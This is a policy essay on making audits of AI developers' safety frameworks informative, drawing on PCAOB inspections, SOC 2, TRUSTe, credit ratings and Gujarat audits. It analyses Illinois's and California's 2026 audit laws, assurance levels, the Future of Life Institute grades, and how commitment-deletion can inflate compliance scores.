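Nearly all listed companies get a clean opinion on their accounts, so investors learn more from these inspections, which show how often auditors did enough work to justify their conclusions. But the board often picks risky audits to inspect, so the deficiency rates are probably higher than for audits in general. An audit with too little evidence may also still reach the right conclusion. And the fall in 2024 could mean that auditors improved or that inspectors became more lenient, just as a high pass rate could mean that companies' accounts are sound or that auditors are lenient.

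Some evidence suggests that inspection makes auditors tougher. Several foreign governments have at times refused to let the board inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

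Inspections work less well if the auditor knows what the inspectors will look at. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let it revise its work on some of them in advance. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on staff exams.

The public sees only part of what inspectors find. The board's reports name the audit firm but not its clients, and criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The promise of confidentiality gives firms a reason to fix them, but without the clients' names, an investor can't find out whether the audit of a company she invests in was deficient.

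An inspector also needs political support. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, but the final law left that part out.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would do more than a registry of auditors, such as the Californian one discussed in the next section, because an auditor can meet the entry requirements and still do careless work. But it would have so few AI audits to inspect at first that the deficiency rates it found would be very imprecise.

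### Security certificates

Many AI developers, like other software companies, have had a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over its customers' data. For a "Type 1" report, the firm assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a "Type 2" report, it also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A customer who hears only that a company "has SOC 2" doesn't know which type of report it has, or whether the auditor noted any exceptions.

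Some sellers of online certificates have been caught approving clients without proper checks. The clearest case is TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals that websites could display to show that they handled personal data properly. TRUSTe promised to recheck each site every year, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it skipped the recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled in 2014 and paid $200,000.

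The seals may have been worse than uninformative. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely as sites without one to be rated untrustworthy by a service that tested for problems such as spam and malicious software. This was probably because dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal and could get one easily. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio of a pass was above 1.

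Even an honest SOC 2 report covers only some of the risks at an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that ordinary security audits are well established, but audits of AI-specific problems, such as model theft, are much less developed. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2 with a certification for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly testing should help when systems change quickly, but it doesn't make the auditor more independent.

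### The case for letting developers choose and pay

Letting AI developers hire and pay their own auditors has practical advantages. The company that creates the risk pays for the audit, so taxpayers don't have to. It can hire an auditor as soon as a model is ready to test, without waiting for a public body to appoint one. It may also show more confidential material to an auditor it trusts, and it often knows better than a regulator which auditors have the right skills.

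But most of these advantages don't require the developer to choose the auditor. In Gujarat, plants now pay for audits but software assigns the auditors. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers a levy and keep a list of approved auditors who can start at short notice.

The developer's control over access is the hardest part to replace. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill to see future models, so they may feel pressure to soften their findings. This applies even to evaluators who take no money from the developer. Gujarat's plants had to use the auditor they were assigned, but a developer in a voluntary scheme can stop cooperating. Changing who pays may therefore achieve little unless auditors also have a legal right to see what they need.

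Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any particular way to pay for audits, because there is so little evidence. They think payment by insurers deserves attention, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. If a policy covers losses up to $500 million, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one.

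Defenders of the auditee-pays model also argue that reputation keeps auditors honest, because nobody will trust a pass from a firm known to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues give this some support, mentioning evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with few auditors, but note that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

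The evidence from credit ratings is less encouraging. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite research that found ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market.

Reputation should therefore work best when mistakes soon become public, when the people who rely on the rating help choose the auditor, and when no single client provides much of the auditor's income. AI audits don't fit these conditions well. Serious failures are rare, so a lenient auditor may go undetected for years. An auditor with four equal clients also loses 25% of her income if she offends one, compared with 1% for an auditor with 100.

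### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns auditors at random | Auditees shop for a lenient auditor, or replace a strict one as X did | Strong as part of the Gujarat package; separate effect unknown |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee that covers the work | Auditors need to please the client, or cut prices until they can't afford to test | Strong as part of the same package; in New York, a fixed price alone didn't prevent leniency |
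| Random, unannounced back-checks | Auditors invent or skip evidence | Strong as part of the same package, with a hint of a separate effect |
| Pay for accuracy | Careful work earns the auditor nothing extra | Moderate: reporting changed when the bonuses began, but not in a randomised test |
| Customers pay instead of the auditee | Auditors depend on the auditee for income | Moderate: a correlation across nearly 17,000 factory audits |
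| Different people do the audit every few years | Auditors become less critical of a familiar client | Weak to moderate: a correlation in the same audits; Gujarat's limit on repeat audits wasn't enough |
| Auditors can't sell other services to the auditee | Leniency protects more profitable business | Weak: inferred from garages that test and repair cars |
| A public body inspects auditors | Nobody checks whether the auditor did the work | Moderate: comparisons of foreign firms, not an experiment |
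| Auditors have a legal right of access | Developers can shut out a critical auditor | Untested in the studies above; the argument rests on how AI evaluators work now |
| Reliance on reputation | Lenient auditors lose credibility | Mixed, and weakest where failures are rare and clients are few |

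## How to tell whether audits of AI safety frameworks will separate developers

The first compulsory audits of AI developers will take place in Illinois, where the law already settles many of the choices about grades, auditors and publication. California regulates the auditors but doesn't require audits. Elsewhere, audits depend on companies' promises.

### What the laws and pledges require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the yearly audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws that also regulate large AI developers.

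The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

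The auditor must state in her report whether the developer "substantially complied" with these rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. She must also describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest and list the kinds of information she reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

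Regulators may see little more of an audit report than the public does. Under the act, the developer sends them the redacted copy, although some summaries of the law say they receive the full report. They can ask for access to the report itself, but the developer may redact that too.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". These auditors must report to the state every year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they don't have to report how many developers passed.

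The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), each audit report must include the results, the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The law bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work.

Neither California law requires developers to be audited. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a developer that expects a good result has a reason to volunteer for one.

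California may go further. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to consult national experts and send him recommendations by 16 November 2026 on questions including whether designated auditors should work on site at AI companies and whether they should verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, while the White House accord promises only an outside auditor or evaluator.

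A federal law could eventually replace some of these requirements. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

### Will nearly everyone pass in Illinois?

Illinois will have few developers to audit. From 2027, the state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders will know how many audit reports to expect and can notice if one is missing. If there are eight developers and all pass, the long-run failure rate could still be as high as 31%, by the formula used earlier for small samples. But a regulator with only eight reports can read them all, so it doesn't need a rating as a shortcut.

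The developers will also write most of the standard themselves. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as protecting models from theft and responding to incidents. A developer can't leave out a subject, but it largely decides how much to promise on each.

Existing frameworks suggest that some developers will commit to little. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, reviewers complained that frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They also pointed out that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, which an auditor can't fault if the framework allows it.

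The verdict has only two values, and the act doesn't define "substantially". One auditor might tolerate three material deviations while another tolerates none. But both have to describe the deviations, so readers can separate two developers with the same verdict by reading those descriptions.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't stop the developer from replacing an auditor it is unhappy with.

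A shortage of qualified auditors could limit how much developers can shop around for one. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm and find none strong in everything. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about advanced AI, while firms that test AI models have the opposite problem. The obvious solution is for them to work together, and Illinois lets auditors contract with people who have the technical expertise.

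Disclosure in Illinois is better than in many other regimes, since the public will get a redacted report as well as a summary. But the act doesn't specify who writes the summary, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer should write it to reduce bias. Developers can also redact anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which could cover much of the technical evidence. They have to describe and justify each redaction, so readers can at least compare how much different developers hide.

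AI developers also change their products quickly. Under the act, a developer must publish a safety report with each new model, but it doesn't need a new audit. If it releases a major model every three months, a rating that is almost a year old may predate three or four of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses when those conditions change. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such changes sooner, but they might also grow less critical as they get to know the staff, as factory auditors seem to.

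Finally, failing an audit could be expensive. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably cost a company more than the fines, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review could help prove negligence if it shows that a company knew about a danger and didn't respond properly. Auditors will know about these risks when they decide whether a deviation is material.

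Together, these conditions make a very high pass rate likely in Illinois. They also give developers a reason to promise less, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one.

### How to reach 100% by deleting promises

Suppose a developer's framework contains 40 commitments and the auditor finds that it kept 36, or 90%. Before the next audit, the developer deletes the four commitments it broke and changes nothing else, so it now keeps 36 out of 36, or 100%.

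The opposite can happen to a developer that becomes more ambitious. It might, for example, keep its original 40 commitments, add ten harder ones and meet six of the ten.

| | Commitments | Kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Next audit, after deleting the four broken commitments | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| Next audit, after adding ten harder commitments instead | 50 | 42 | 84% |

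The developer in the last row does six more things for safety than it did before, but its score falls. Comparing developers by the share of commitments they keep can therefore rank one that does less for safety above one that does more.

Illinois's act requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can compare the two versions and see what was deleted. But the auditor checks only for compliance, and a developer that publishes a poor justification still complies. The act also doesn't specify which version the auditor should use if the framework changes partway through the year. If she uses only the latest, a developer that had been breaking a commitment since January could delete it in November and still pass.

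An auditor can solve most of this by starting from the list of commitments in force at the start of the year. Her report on the developer above would then read "36 kept, four broken and later withdrawn". The following year, she could list the four withdrawn commitments on a separate line so that the total doesn't drop from 40 to 36 without explanation.

A developer can have good reason to delete a commitment. It may have promised to run a test that every new model now passes easily, when its staff could better spend the time on a harder one. The auditor should therefore state whether the developer replaced each withdrawn commitment with something at least as protective. This means judging whether the commitments are adequate, so a regulator who wants an answer has to ask for more than a compliance review.

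### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, whether it would consider a pause depends partly on its lead over competitors.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because less careful companies would carry on and set the pace. This is a serious argument, particularly if the company that pauses also loses its influence over the rest of the industry. But every other developer can make it too. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause, and its reviewers fear a race to the bottom in which each company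 points to the others.

Whoever is right, a compliance review would probably not have detected the change. A company can't break a promise to pause until the conditions for pausing arise. If they never arose, Anthropic was complying with its old promise in January and its new policy in March. It would have received the same score both times, despite dropping what may have been its most important commitment.

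A reviewer judging whether the framework was adequate would have noticed Anthropic's retreat, but would also have had to weigh the rest of the framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed risk thresholds, outside checks on whether it follows its procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. They gave its framework a B−, the highest grade of nine companies, but the grade alone doesn't show one reviewer's judgment that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere.

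### Three ways to check compliance

Two auditors given the same framework and evidence can reach different ratings because they turn promises into tests differently. Homewood and colleagues describe three methods for doing this.

The simplest audit method is to grade each commitment as written, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". This is cheap, and outsiders can easily follow the result because it uses the developer's own words. But if those words are vague, the grade depends heavily on how the auditor interprets them.

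The auditor can instead break each commitment into specific controls and check whether each one is in place, as with the five controls for a safety case. Auditors are more likely to agree about whether a meeting took place than about whether a company "takes feedback seriously". However, the company, or a firm it hires, normally writes the list of controls before the review, so a developer could write both its commitments and the test of whether it kept them.

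The third method grades how mature a process is. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a commitment to forecast when future models will reach dangerous levels of capability:

1. The company does little or no forecasting.
2. It forecasts on a regular cycle, and managers take some notice.
3. It follows a fully documented process, and managers use the forecasts in their decisions about preparing for dangerous capabilities.
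4. It also tracks how accurate its forecasts are and brings in outside experts.
5. Its accuracy matches that of the best forecasters, and the auditor can recalculate the scores.

Suppose four developers all make a forecast every quarter, but they are at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the maturity scale, where the usual target is level 3. An auditor who asks only whether they make quarterly forecasts will pass all four. An auditor who uses the scale will fail the developer at level 2, and if she publishes the levels, readers can tell all four apart.

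Maturity levels also leave developers room to improve after they pass. But they cost more to set up, and auditors rarely use them to check compliance, so there isn't much experience to draw on. Maturity levels also reward orderly processes, even when a company needs one urgent repair. For example, a company could have an excellent process for forecasting dangers but no good plan for responding to them.

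The choice of method matters most when the public sees only the verdict. Readers need to know whether "compliant" means that the developer met the wording of its framework, that the auditor ticked every control on the developer's list, or that the developer's processes reached level 3.

### Why a pass needs its level beside it

Two auditors who use the same method may differ in how much they could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this.

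Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular AI system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

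Nobody has measured how many deficient developers an audit at each level would catch, so the figures below are invented to show why the level matters. Suppose that 20 out of 100 developers are deficient, that a shallow audit catches 30% of them and a deeper one catches 60%, and that neither fails a sound developer.

| | Shallow audit | Deeper audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that pass | 94 | 88 |
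| Deficient developers among them | 14 | 8 |
| Chance that a developer that passed is deficient | 14.9% | 9.1% |

A pass in the deeper audit is stronger evidence that a developer is sound. But if outsiders hear only that a developer passed, they won't give it extra credit for choosing the deeper audit. That audit would double a deficient developer's chance of failing, from 30% to 60%, and would cost a sound developer more for the same result. Reporting a pass without the audit's level therefore encourages developers to choose the shallowest audit that counts.

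Under the Illinois act, two auditors with the same legal rights could see quite different amounts of evidence. The act entitles an auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, but the developer can make her read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must describe the method and the information reviewed. There is no standard label that a busy customer could look for, but a regulator could add one.

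### What graders with no clients find

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade AI companies without working for them, so they can't lose a client by giving a low grade. They come nowhere near passing every company.

The institute's index for summer 2026 covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

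| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

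The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, but its text gives a C+ for the same score. The C fits the other grades better, because a C+ seems to require at least 2.3. OpenAI scored 0.02 below that, so the scores are more useful than the letter grades here.

The overall grades could carry at most 2.2 bits of information, compared with zero if every company passes. The spread of grades also varies by area. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, six of the nine companies got an F.

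SaferAI's method is narrower because it scores only the published frameworks, and most such scores were low. The two graders aren't fully independent. The institute's own panel gave its grades, but the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of the evidence SaferAI had collected. If both graders rate a framework as weak, that is better evidence than one opinion, but not as good as two separate investigations.

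The main objection to both is that they rely mostly on public material. The institute accepts this and admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety, has to assume official reports are truthful, and can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft.

The survey column shows how much this could matter. The five companies that answered are also the top five. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that overlap would be one in 126. Careful companies may also be more open, or companies that answer may get better grades because the reviewers have more information. Whether a company answered is also one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered in earlier rounds but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. However, the reviewers also had serious complaints about its conduct, including reports that people had used its chatbot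 to make sexual images of children.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could have excellent safety practices and still disagree with that policy. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and lets reviewers choose their own weights, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F.

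For these reasons, the grades shouldn't replace an audit, but they are still useful. Outside graders judge whether a framework is any good, which a compliance auditor doesn't do, and they can give a low grade without losing income. The auditor can check claims that the graders have to take on trust. A regulator could use both by giving auditors a list of the claims outside graders couldn't verify, starting with those about protection against theft.

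### Eight developers that all pass

Suppose auditors have examined eight developers and concluded that all eight substantially complied. You can't tell from the ratings which developer is safer. The table adds details that a fuller summary could include. In this invented example, an AAL-1 auditor has read documents and tested a model, and an AAL-2 auditor has also interviewed staff and searched system logs. "Documents only" means the audit didn't reach AAL-1.

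| Developer | Level of audit | Severe findings (still open) | Minor findings (still open) | Median time to repair | Oldest open finding | Commitments withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AAL-2 | 2 (0) | 9 (1) | 21 days | 10 days | 0 |
| B | AAL-2 | 0 | 4 (0) | 30 days | None | 0 |
| C | Documents only | 0 | 1 (0) | 14 days | None | 0 |
| D | Documents only | 0 | 0 | No repairs | None | 4 |
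| E | AAL-2 | 1 (1) | 3 (0) | 25 days | 160 days | 0 |
| F | AAL-1 | 0 | 6 (5) | 12 days | 210 days | 0 |
| G | AAL-1 | 1 (0) | 5 (1) | 45 days | 30 days | 0 |
| H | AAL-1 | 1 (1) | 4 (2) | 90 days | 120 days | 0 |

Ranking the developers by their number of findings would be a mistake. D had no findings, but its auditor only read documents, and D withdrew four commitments during the year. A had the most findings, 11, after a much more thorough audit, and it has already repaired the two severe problems its auditor found.

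Repair times can also mislead. F has the shortest median, 12 days, but only because it has repaired one of its six findings. The other five are still open, one of them after 210 days. E also looks prompt if we count only its three minor repairs, but its severe finding has been open for 160 days. A summary should always show the age of open findings next to the repair times for closed ones.

An insurer should worry most about E and H, which each have a severe finding they haven't fixed. She might charge them more, or refuse to cover them until they fix it. If a severe open finding limited the grade, as suggested earlier, neither would have passed. G also had a severe finding, but fixed it. F's findings are minor, but its slowness might make her doubt how it would deal with a serious one.

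B has the best record of the developers whose auditors looked closely. C might be just as good, or it might have severe problems that don't appear in its documents. C and D both need deeper audits before anyone tries to rank them, and D should also explain the four withdrawn commitments.

The fuller summary gives the insurer different questions to ask different developers, though it doesn't rank them neatly from first to eighth. It reveals no technical details, so redacting most of it would be hard to justify. The Illinois act already requires auditors to describe material deviations and the evidence they reviewed, but not to publish repair times, the severity of each finding or a count of withdrawn commitments. Regulators, insurers or large customers would have to ask for these.

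### Warning signs after two rounds

Illinois can't have two rounds of results before 2029. The first round may also be unusual, because the duty to follow a framework and the duty to hire an auditor begin on the same day, which leaves the earliest auditors little past conduct to check. Two rounds from the same few developers won't support firm statistical conclusions either. But a regulator who reads the reports side by side could look for these signs that the ratings no longer tell her much:

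- **The promises shrink while the scores rise.** She can count the commitments in each framework, and how many of them name a number, a deadline or a responsible person. If that second count falls while nearly everyone complies, developers are probably making their frameworks easier to follow.
- **Auditors see less.** More audits rely on documents alone, or developers redact more of each report, while the verdicts stay the same.
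- **Somebody else finds the problems.** Illinois protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a whistleblower or an incident exposes a long-standing breach that the auditor had every chance to find, the regulator should doubt that auditor's other passes too.
- **Deviations vanish and nothing else improves.** Auditors report many material deviations in the first round and almost none in the second, but incidents are as common as before. Only the state can check this properly for each developer, because it will publish incident data without names and only in total.
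- **The reports become interchangeable.** She can remove the developers' names from the reports and ask an expert to pick out the more careful companies. If the expert can't do better than chance, the reports contain too little to separate them.
- **Nobody reads past the verdict.** Insurers charge every developer that passes the same price, and customers ask whether a developer passed but never for the report. They may have decided that the reports don't help them, or they may simply not have looked, so she should ask them which.
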